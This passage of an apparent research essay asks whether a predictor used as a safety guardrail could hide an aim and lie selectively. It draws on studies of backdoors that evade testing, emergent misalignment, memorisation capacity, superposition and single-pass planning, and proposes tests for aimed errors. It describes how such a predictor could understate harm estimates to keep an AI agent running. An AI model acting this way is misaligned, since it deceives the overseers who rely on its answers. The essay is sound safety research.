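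The individual answers were less stable. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5. With four equally common options, two runs would choose the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since such small models get many questions wrong.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the models' predictions became less alike while each model's loss fell. The predictions then slowly became more alike, and did so faster in larger models. But on rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it, when they all spread probability almost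 evenly.

The result for rare words is closer to selective deviation than the result for pixelated photographs. The words came from held-out text of the same kind as the training data, so the models differed on inputs that training covers, though thinly. However, Fehlauer and colleagues tested models far smaller than current ones, on fewer than 5,000 pieces of text, all in English.

Evidence from larger models is limited because repeated runs are expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their average scores across a range of tasks were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, while their scores on a narrower grammar test spanned 1.6 points.

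Training runs sometimes fall into distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, one cluster of runs did well on the longer numbers and another did poorly.

Sometimes every run has the same fault. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that nine runs of a 160-million-parameter model all went through a stage of scoring below chance on a test with a repeated name, averaging 27.7 percent accuracy. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name shifted all nine toward the right answer. The runs were wrong in the same direction, but the error was related to repetition and served no apparent purpose.

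### Bad behaviour in rare contexts

Recent work on misbehaving language models also finds differences that an ordinary test can miss. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code, with two seeds for each. The insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1 behave clearly worse with both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was clear with one seed and narrowly missed statistical significance with the other. Since the effect was in the same direction with both seeds, this is only weak evidence that the two Llama runs differed.

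*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that the bad behaviour can depend on context. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, some of which were poisonous, then asked them each question in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. Both models gave more misaligned answers to the maritime versions, so a test with only the ordinary questions would have underestimated the problem. However, the researchers had put the bad examples into the training data, and the trigger was a question's resemblance to those examples, regardless of what the answer might cause.

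Developers can try to predict rare behaviour before it appears. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted response. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so developers can make forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the probabilities of individual rare events.

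The predictor that lies on one question in 100 million would tell about ten lies in a billion queries. Forecasting those lies from a sample of a million queries depends on near misses, meaning queries that make lying somewhat more likely without usually producing it. If a predictor switched sharply from honest answers to lies, the first million queries might contain no near misses.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

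*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically how far two models can differ without anyone being able to tell. It studies classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on them. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a way to produce backdoored models that no efficient tester can distinguish from the originals by querying them. Without the key, the tester cannot find an input on which a backdoored model and its original differ. Seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help the tester make new ones.

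Another theorem covers testers who can inspect the model itself. It applies to one training method, random Fourier features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve in the worst case, then a network trained this way can have a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even with all the network's weights and the training data. In both theorems, "efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

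For a backdoor to be undetectable by testing, the inputs that trigger it must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since otherwise the model's accuracy would reveal it. A predictor can therefore match an honest one on every feasible test without being honest, so testing answers alone cannot prove honesty in general.

The theorems concern models that someone has deliberately altered, however, and are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. A hidden aim would also need a different trigger, because the backdoor responds to inputs that only the key holder can make, while a selective deviator has to recognise opportunities in questions that people ask for ordinary reasons. Testers can write such questions themselves. A predictor could instead deviate only when the input contains something testers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, but it would then miss nearly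 every chance to advance its aim.

### Whether accidental differences are evidence for hidden aims

These studies show that models with similar average scores can behave differently on unusual inputs, so a good average score is a weak reason to dismiss selective deviation. The 100 BERT models scored within 1.2 points of each other but ranged from never recognising a swapped sentence to usually recognising it.

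They also provide real examples of many errors with a single cause, which the illustrative figure of 10^−20,000 doesn't account for. A BERT model that uses word matching as a shortcut makes thousands of related errors. If approving harmful replies depended on a similar shortcut, some runs might approve most of them and others very few.

But these differences are far from evidence of an aim. They mostly appear on unfamiliar inputs or where training gave little guidance, and nothing suggests that they depend on an answer's consequences. For example, a word-matching model labels one sentence as following from the other whether or not anyone will act on the label.

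None of these studies found a model whose errors favoured some outcome in the world, but this is only weak evidence against such models, because none of the studies tested for such errors and most of the models were probably incapable of pursuing an outcome.

Underspecification makes it more likely that a trained predictor deviates somewhere, but it doesn't show what share of deviations serve a goal. It is also unclear from the comparisons between model sizes whether underspecification shrinks in larger models, because the larger language models became more alike while the larger image classifiers still varied.

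Differences between runs could be useful for safety in a system like Kosoy's, which requests help when its networks disagree. The image classifiers disagreed about twice as often on ObjectNet as on comparable ordinary photographs, which suggests that disagreement can flag unfamiliar inputs. But a system that requested help with half of its unfamiliar inputs would be very inconvenient. Comparing the BERT models also would not have revealed their errors on passive sentences, because all 100 models made them. This supports Hubinger's objection that similarly trained networks behave alike.

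### How to test whether errors serve an outcome

An experiment on hidden aims has to relate a model's errors to their consequences, since consistent errors alone don't show that the model has an aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which recurs on every attempt at a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. Across the frontier models and tasks they studied, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. They conclude that failures of capable AI may often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

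The measure used by Hägele and colleagues cannot show whether a model deviates selectively. A false belief produces bias just as an aim does, and a few errors that serve an aim would barely change a total dominated by common errors. They also sampled the same trained model repeatedly, so their results do not show how much separate training runs differ.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares runs by using three seeds for each fine-tuned model and taking the majority direction of each cognitive bias. This method can identify a tendency that the runs share, but would miss aims that differ between them. If half the runs favoured one outcome and half its opposite, the average would show no preference. A test for aims therefore has to look for a pattern within each run.

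An artificial world like the one for testing the two counts would also work here. Suppose the predictor's answers to the experimenters' questions influence whether a marker ends up on the left or the right. On half of the questions, an overestimate pushes the marker right, and on the other half an underestimate does. A predictor that tends to overestimate would push it equally in both directions. If all 20 of a predictor's large errors pushed the marker right, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in a million.

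In practice, the experimenters would not know which outcome a predictor might favour. With only ten errors, the chance of all ten favouring a given outcome is one in 1,024, so checking 1,000 unrelated outcomes would produce about one false alarm. To avoid this, they could use half the questions to pick a suspicious outcome and the other half to test it.

They would also need matched questions whose answers have no influence. One way to get them, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses, is to ask for a forecast conditional on people responding in a particular way. Because the question fixes the response, the forecast cannot affect the outcome through that response. A predictor with a false belief should make the same error in both versions, while one with an aim should gain nothing from a false answer when its answer has no influence. The comparison would fail if the aim were too crude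 to distinguish the two versions.

The symmetry that Bengio and colleagues require of training suggests a further check, which is to swap left and right throughout the world and see whether the predictor's errors swap too. If the predictor were aiming for the right-hand side, its errors would still favor the right. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the check needs a swap that moves the relevant events without changing their probability under the prior. Experimenters can build such a swap into an artificial world, but few real harms have an equally likely mirror image.

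Ordinary errors could still hide a rare aim. If a predictor made 1,000 large errors, of which 20 were aimed and the rest went either way at random, about 510 would favour its preferred outcome. Chance alone would give about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the excess would not stand out. The experimenters should concentrate on questions where the answer has the most influence, because a competent deviator should deviate there. They should also train some predictors with a planted aim, because finding no aim in the others means little unless the test can detect a known one.

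## Whether a large network has room for a hidden aim

To deviate selectively, a predictor would have to store a goal, a test for questions whose answers could serve that goal, and a rule for changing those answers. It would already have most of the knowledge these parts rely on. Suppose its goal is to keep a certain AI agent running, and the guardrail uses it to estimate the chance that one of the agent's actions would cause harm. To answer honestly, the predictor already needs information about the agent and the consequences of the action. It would have to add a preference for one outcome, some measure of how much the answer affects that outcome, and an adjustment to the answer. The adjustment could be very simple. In the earlier guardrail example, reporting a 0.12 percent chance of harm instead of 1 percent means subtracting about 2.1 from the log-odds.

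Nobody has measured how much space these additions would take. Suppose for now that they take 10,000 bits, the size of a plain text file with 1,250 characters.

### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much language models can store by training them on invented biographies. Each imaginary person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A model could get these facts right only by storing them, and they amount to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English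 textbooks combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained exactly 704 bits of information. They measured how much a model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the trained model's help than without it. As they added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

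The result depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels that gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. These differences hardly matter for a hidden aim. Storing 10,000 bits would take 5,000 parameters at 2 bits each or 12,500 at 0.8, a tiny fraction of a trillion-parameter network in either case. Such a network could even store a list of occasions for deviating instead of a general test for them. The 214,000-bit list of 10,000 questions from the earlier example would fit in 107,000 parameters at 2 bits each.

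However, these experiments measured what networks store when training repeatedly rewards them for storing it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts useless text, the models' capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact still appeared 100 times in training. If useless text can crowd out facts that training rewards, spare capacity alone is no reason to expect a network to have a goal that training never rewards.

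### Computing with more features than dimensions

A hidden aim takes more than storage, because it also has to affect the network's computation. Researchers often describe this computation in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network detects, such as whether a question concerns an AI agent. A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer with 10,000 neurons has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions to represent more features than the layer has neurons is called superposition.

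Superposition causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If the feature directions are random, two of them in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.01. With 100 other features active, the combined error is about 0.1, small compared with a signal of 1. With 10,000 active, it would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

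*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can also compute this way. The basic task is to detect every pair of features that occur together. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead responds when at least two features from a small random group are active. To check a pair, the network averages the neurons whose groups contain both features, which removes most of the interference. With extra layers to clean up the remaining errors, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a width of 10,000, that is about a million. The clean-up layers double the depth, so some of the saving in width is offset by extra sequential steps, which a single forward pass also limits.

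They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the information needed to read off every pair. For the test for occasions, this means that if a predictor has one feature for harm questions and another for questions about a certain agent, their combination may be readable from its activity without any training to detect it. The predictor would still need to connect that combination to its answer.

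Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on how many features a network can compute in superposition. Representing m features can take as few as log m neurons. For a broad class of tasks that includes detecting pairs, however, computing m features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m bits of parameters, so a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks, because the parameters need enough bits to specify which of a huge number of tasks the network performs.

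Superposition therefore saves neurons, but each computed feature still requires parameters. For a network that computes 100 million features, the lower bound is about 27 bits per feature, and Adler and Shavit's construction uses about 700 parameters per feature. If a hidden aim needed 10,000 extra features, it would take at least 270,000 bits by the first figure and about 7 million parameters by the second. These figures are rough, because the theorems leave constant factors open and real networks may work differently. Hänni and colleagues assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, and they acknowledge that their whole approach to the problem could be "thoroughly confused". *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network for the pairs task, but the experiment limited only the number of neurons and allowed plenty of parameters, so it did not test the limits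 on parameters.

### What the missing parameters would cost

Scaling laws offer a way to convert parameters into loss. These are equations, fitted to many trained models, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known form comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. With a fixed amount of data, only the term A/N^α depends on size. If a network gives up a small share s of its parameters, its loss should rise by about s × α × A/N^α.

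Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the equation and found A = 482 and α = 0.348. For a trillion parameters, A/N^α is then 0.0323 nats, and multiplying by α gives 0.0112. Setting aside one parameter in a million would therefore raise the loss by about 0.000000011 nats per token, roughly a quarter of the 0.000000045 nats that the misleading answers add in the running example.

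| Set aside in a trillion-parameter network | Parameters | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits, at 2 bits per parameter | 5,000 | 0.00000000006 |
| A list of 10,000 questions | 107,000 | 0.000000001 |
| One parameter in a million | 1 million | 0.00000001 |
| 10,000 features, by Adler and Shavit's construction | 7 million | 0.00000008 |
| One parameter in a hundred | 10 billion | 0.0001 |

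The same formula helps estimate the overhead of looking for opportunities to mislead. The millionth of a nat per question in the earlier example corresponds to giving up around 90 million parameters. An aim would need fairly elaborate machinery of its own to use that many.

A million parameters are a thousandth of a billion-parameter network, and losing them would raise its loss by about 0.00012 nats, some 11,000 times the increase in the trillion-parameter network. Experiments on small models could therefore fail to produce hidden aims simply because the machinery for such an aim raises the loss much more at that size.

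These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The Chinchilla models had at most about 16 billion parameters, so a trillion parameters is far outside the range of the data. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the results from the colours of points on a published chart, which gave each loss to within about 0.01 nats. Nobody has observed a difference of a hundred-millionth of a nat, and the estimate assumes that the fitted curve stays smooth at that scale. It also assumes that losing parameters has the same effect as training a slightly smaller network.

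The choice of fit makes little difference to the result. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original analysis had stopped its fitting procedure too early, but the original constants give almost the same result, 0.000000012 nats. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula fits the Chinchilla data less well than more flexible methods do, yet its refitted constants also give 0.000000011 nats. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) defends the study's advice about how to divide computing power between model size and data, which is a different use of the formula. The kind of data makes a larger difference. With the constants for computer code in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the result is about 0.0000000004 nats, nearly 30 times lower.

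### The case that no capacity is idle

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2025, a year before their formal safety argument, Bengio and his co-authors argue that a network which approximates Bayesian answers never has enough computation to calculate them exactly, because its size, training time and time per answer are all too limited. Any extra task, such as long-term planning for a hidden aim like a takeover, would therefore make its predictions less precise somewhere else.

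Their design strengthens this argument. One network proposes theories of the world and another answers questions, and the theories can generate as many practice cases for the second network as the developers have the compute for. An ordinary language model might run out of data and have capacity left over, but the question-answering network would always have more to learn, so a larger one should always do better.

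They compare the effect to how scientists use theories. In principle, the equations of quantum physics describe large molecules, but solving them takes far too much computation, so chemists get better predictions from approximate theories. Similarly, training with limited computation should favour whatever gives the most accuracy per unit of computation, and machinery for pursuing an aim adds no accuracy.

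Current language models also have far more training data than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 520 tokens. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they were full, then memorised less and learned more general patterns. One explanation they mention is that a full model has to share information between examples to save space.

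If this is right, more data should make each parameter more valuable, but the Chinchilla formula cannot show this because it adds the contributions of size and data separately. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in several hundred training runs, mostly of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. They found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss more than their separate effects would suggest. The benefit of an extra parameter grew roughly as D^0.13, where D is the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data would make each parameter about 80 percent more valuable. This supports the argument, but the loss added by giving up a million parameters would stay at the same order of magnitude.

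A full network can also make room by giving up whatever is least useful. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a toy model in which, when superposition is weak, the loss depends on how often the unlearned features occur. A small hidden mechanism might then displace only a feature that almost never occurs. When superposition is strong, the toy model represents nearly all the features, and its loss comes from interference between them and falls in proportion to 1/width. Language models show a similar trend, with a fitted exponent of 0.91, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this does not establish interference as the cause throughout the network. If it is the cause, adding a feature would interfere slightly with many others. A feature that is active on one question in 100 million would do this very rarely, but the features that check every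 question for an opportunity to deviate could do it more often.

The argument of Bengio and colleagues is therefore convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on how much machinery an aim needs. An elaborate planner that took up 1 percent of a trillion-parameter network would raise the loss by 0.0001 nats, about 2,500 times as much as the lies in the running example. However, a predictor has to forecast what people, companies and AI agents will do, and some of them plan. If it could use the machinery for forecasting their plans to pursue its own aim, it would need only extra connections, and the resulting increase in loss could be tiny. Whether training acts on so small an increase is a separate question.

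### What pruning shows

One argument that large networks have spare room is that researchers can remove much of them with little effect on performance. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, set 60 percent of the weights in two models of about 175 billion parameters to zero without retraining, and the models' predictions got negligibly worse. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole layers from several open models and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. Scores on question-answering tests held up until a large share of the layers was gone, in some cases close to half.

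The first result is weaker than it looks, because developers had trained both models on only about two tokens per parameter. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues suggests that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, and many recent models have had hundreds or more. Models with so little training probably have unused capacity. The layer experiments included models with much more training, but they do not show that the removed layers contributed nothing to prediction, because a model's multiple-choice score can stay the same while its probabilities get worse.

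Experiments with weight precision also suggest that most of the digits in a weight store nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits each without losing any stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights and found that capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The unused digits are still not free space for a hidden aim, since ordinary training apparently could not use them to store random strings.

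Redundancy also seems to shrink as training data grows. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding a trained model's weights does more damage the more data the model was trained on. This fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that a heavily trained network has little spare capacity.

On balance, the pruning evidence shows that many parameters matter very little to average performance, but not that they do nothing. In these tests, a weight that stores a fact needed once in 100 million questions would look as useless as an idle one. A hidden aim could use either kind of weight, since taking over an idle one would not raise average loss and displacing the rare fact would barely raise it.

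### Measuring what an aim displaces

Experimenters could use random strings to test directly whether a hidden mechanism takes up capacity. They could train a small model on a prediction task and on more random strings than it can memorise, so that it has no spare capacity. They would then train a second model the same way, adding examples that teach it to give wrong answers whenever doing so serves a chosen outcome. If the second model memorises less random text than the first, the shortfall would measure the capacity that the mechanism uses.

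A model with a million parameters should memorise about 3.5 million bits. A mechanism that used 10,000 bits would displace about 0.3 percent of them, so the experimenters would probably need many pairs of runs to distinguish the effect from chance. If the second model memorised just as much as the first, the mechanism would be using capacity that was idle or shared. To find out which, they could repeat the test with a prediction task that does not involve planning or goals. If the mechanism displaced memorised bits only in this version, that would suggest it had been sharing machinery used for the original task.

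The experimenters should also vary the amount of training data per parameter. If displacement rises with more data, experiments on small, lightly trained networks will underestimate how much a hidden aim displaces in heavily trained ones. The experimenters could also check the pruning results by measuring the probabilities that pruned models assign to answers to rare questions. If the share of weights that can be removed without harming even those answers fell toward zero in heavily trained models, the claim that such networks have no idle capacity would be much stronger.

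## Whether a single forward pass has time for goal-directed reasoning

A network large enough to hold a hidden aim also needs enough sequential steps of computation to act on it. When the Scientist AI predictor answers directly, it has one forward pass to work out the honest answer, decide whether to depart from it and choose a false one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer works on the output of the layer before. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the previous result can therefore have only about as many steps as the network has layers. A wider network does more computation at each layer but doesn't allow a longer chain. A longer question doesn't either, because information from earlier words reaches later ones only by moving up through the layers.

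### How long the chain can be

Layers are a rough unit, since each one contains several operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks a network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and counts the longest chain of them. Adding 1,000 numbers counts as ten operations in sequence, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. The "opaque serial depth" of a system is the longest chain that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written word. The paper calculates that this depth is at most 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

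Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the length of the input in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. A network with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and an input of a million tokens has a depth of about 9,300. Doubling the width would add only 400, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead had models write out more of their reasoning.

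### What fixed depth rules out

Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of fixed depth and manageable size whose gates count how many of their inputs are on. Under standard conjectures, this class excludes deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph of any size, a simple model of multi-step reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a problem closer to goal-directed reasoning, which is planning when each action has partly random results. Under widely believed conjectures, even circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the problem's size cannot solve it in general.

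These results concern inputs of unlimited length, and a fixed network can do much more on short ones. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a transformer that finds paths in a graph by repeatedly doubling the length it can search. It starts with every pair of points that share an edge, then checks every midpoint at once to find all pairs joined by a path of up to two edges, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, so a network with d layers can handle graphs of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, which is 64 points for 32 layers and about a billion for 80. However, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace for n points, or 262,144 tokens for 64 points, so a billion points is not practical.

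Merrill and Sabharwal also tested how depth helps transformers learn a sequential task, which was to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. According to their fitted trends, adding about five layers doubled the number of rearrangements a network could follow, while doubling its width added only about seven rearrangements.

Depth therefore rules out a general-purpose planner inside one forward pass and makes long chains of dependent steps difficult. A predictor with a hidden aim might not need either, because it would face questions of ordinary length and could miss some opportunities and still pursue its aim. A few dependent steps would fit easily into a network with 100 layers.

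### What a deviating predictor has to compute

For each question, the predictor would have to recognise whether the situation matters to its aim, judge whether a false answer would help, and choose one that fits its other answers.

Recognition can run beside the prediction, because a wide layer can check many features of a question at once.

How long the judgment takes depends on the question. An honest economic forecast may not depend on how people will react to it, but a deviating predictor would have to work out their response to each of several possible answers, which adds steps. The guardrail's questions make this much easier because they already ask what would follow if the action went ahead, and a falsely low estimate of harm leads the guardrail to allow the action. The predictor has to model that future anyway, so it would only need to assess how well that future suits its aim while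 it assesses the harm.

A transformer can change its answer within a single layer, because each layer adds its output to a running total that determines the final answer. To subtract 2.1 from the log-odds of harm, as in the earlier guardrail example, a layer only has to add a suitable amount to that total. It can do this without the honest estimate if it makes the same subtraction for every question about a favoured agent. The predictor would then tell many unnecessary lies, but they would add little to the expected loss. If the honest probability of harm were 0.01 percent, the subtraction would add about 0.0001 nats to the expected loss on that question, a hundredth of the loss from reporting 0.12 percent in place of 1 percent. A predictor that lied only when it had to would need the honest estimate first, so it would have to decide late in the pass.

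Making a false answer consistent with the network's other answers creates a timing problem. If the network adopted a false belief in an early layer, such as that the agent has no internet access, later layers would compute the consequences and produce a coherent answer. But it would have to adopt the belief before it had computed whether the honest answer was inconvenient. If it computed the honest estimate first and adjusted it at the end, few layers would be left to check whether the new answer agreed with its answers to related questions.

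The predictor also has no memory between forward passes, so each pass has access only to its own question. Helping one agent at every opportunity requires only a shared preference in the weights, but lying on exactly one of three related questions requires coordination across passes, because the predictor has no record of whether it has already lied. A single forward pass therefore suits simple, uniform schemes better than schemes that depend on what happened in earlier passes.

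### The price of checking every question

A standard transformer runs all its layers on every question, including the ones it answers honestly, so it has to run the computation that detects opportunities to deviate each time. A quick preliminary test, such as whether the question involves an AI agent, would not let the model skip the layers that perform the later tests. But it could keep the features used in those tests inactive on most questions, which would reduce their interference with the prediction.

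The steps that run alongside the prediction mainly require the storage and width already estimated. Any step that must follow the honest estimate could also take extra time. Suppose a network with 100 layers had to finish its estimate one layer early and used the whole last layer to decide whether to lie. That layer would hold about 1 percent of the network's parameters, as much as the elaborate planner considered earlier, and diverting it from prediction would raise the loss far more than the lies themselves.

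A goal-directed predictor probably wouldn't need to give up a whole layer to decide whether to lie. Earlier studies suggest that transformers improve their predictions gradually from layer to layer. The prediction a few layers before the end might be good enough for making that decision, and most of each remaining layer could keep refining the honest answer. The decision would then take up only a small number of neurons. This argument is rough, but an experiment could test it by giving networks of different depths the same goal and measuring how much worse their honest answers get.

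### Look-ahead in a chess network

A chess network provides some of the best evidence that trained networks reason about the future within one forward pass. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It has 15 layers and picks a move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not.

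For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing its activity at one square with the activity from the altered board. The important square was often the one where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration.

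Jenner and colleagues also found a component in the twelfth layer that carries information from the later move back to the first one. Setting one of its values to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable values in the network, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple decoder predicted the later move's destination from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

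*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depth varies greatly with the position.

This result is especially relevant to a pure predictor because the network was itself learning to predict what a planner would choose, and it developed look-ahead to do so. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied had been trained on the results of searches run by an earlier version. A predictor that has to forecast the plans of people and AI agents might develop similar machinery. However, Leela's look-ahead serves the task that training rewarded, and a predictor with a hidden aim would have to use it for a different purpose.

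Jenner and colleagues also chose difficult puzzles that the network solved, where look-ahead was likely. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

### How far language models plan without writing

Language models seem to manage only short chains of reasoning when they have to discover the steps themselves. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph with several equally long branches leading out from a centre, and named the point at the end of one branch. The model had to answer immediately with the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is the right one, so the model has to trace the connections, usually backward from the end.

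A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve graphs with branches three steps long, but not four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both far larger, reached five steps after fine-tuning and did no better than guessing when trained on six. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached seven steps with a few worked examples in the prompt and its usual reasoning switched off. These limits are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

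The models' main difficulty was discovering the method. Some models that had learned to solve shorter graphs could then handle up to eight steps, although training directly on eight-step graphs did not work. When models failed on longer graphs, they often chose the right branch but named a point partway along it, as if they had run out of steps. When allowed to write out the steps, models learned to solve 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass.

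This problem would be harder for a model with a hidden aim, since training on prediction would not reward planning toward that aim even when the plan was correct. But ordinary text contains both easy and hard examples of people's plans, which resembles the mixed training that worked much better. A model that learned to trace those plans in order to predict them might not have to learn the method again for its hidden aim.

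Combining separately learned facts can also be difficult. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, failed to answer questions that required joining two of those facts without written steps. They could succeed when one of the two facts was real. A predictor might similarly know that a question concerns a certain agent and that this agent matters to its aim, yet fail to connect the two in one pass.

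Planning one word ahead is easier to find. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found internal features for the planned word in models from the Qwen-3 family. Suppressing those features made the models less likely to choose "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got such sentences right, though smaller ones had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

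There is more disagreement about longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 Anthropic study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before starting the next line, and changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In their own experiments, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence of planning in the poem tested on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

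*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, based on experiments that altered their internal activity. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied different interventions to small open models and could change the rhyme only as the model wrote it, never from the end of the previous line. It also notes that the Anthropic researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of their poems. Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement, but none of these studies shows a language model silently working through a long, unfamiliar plan.

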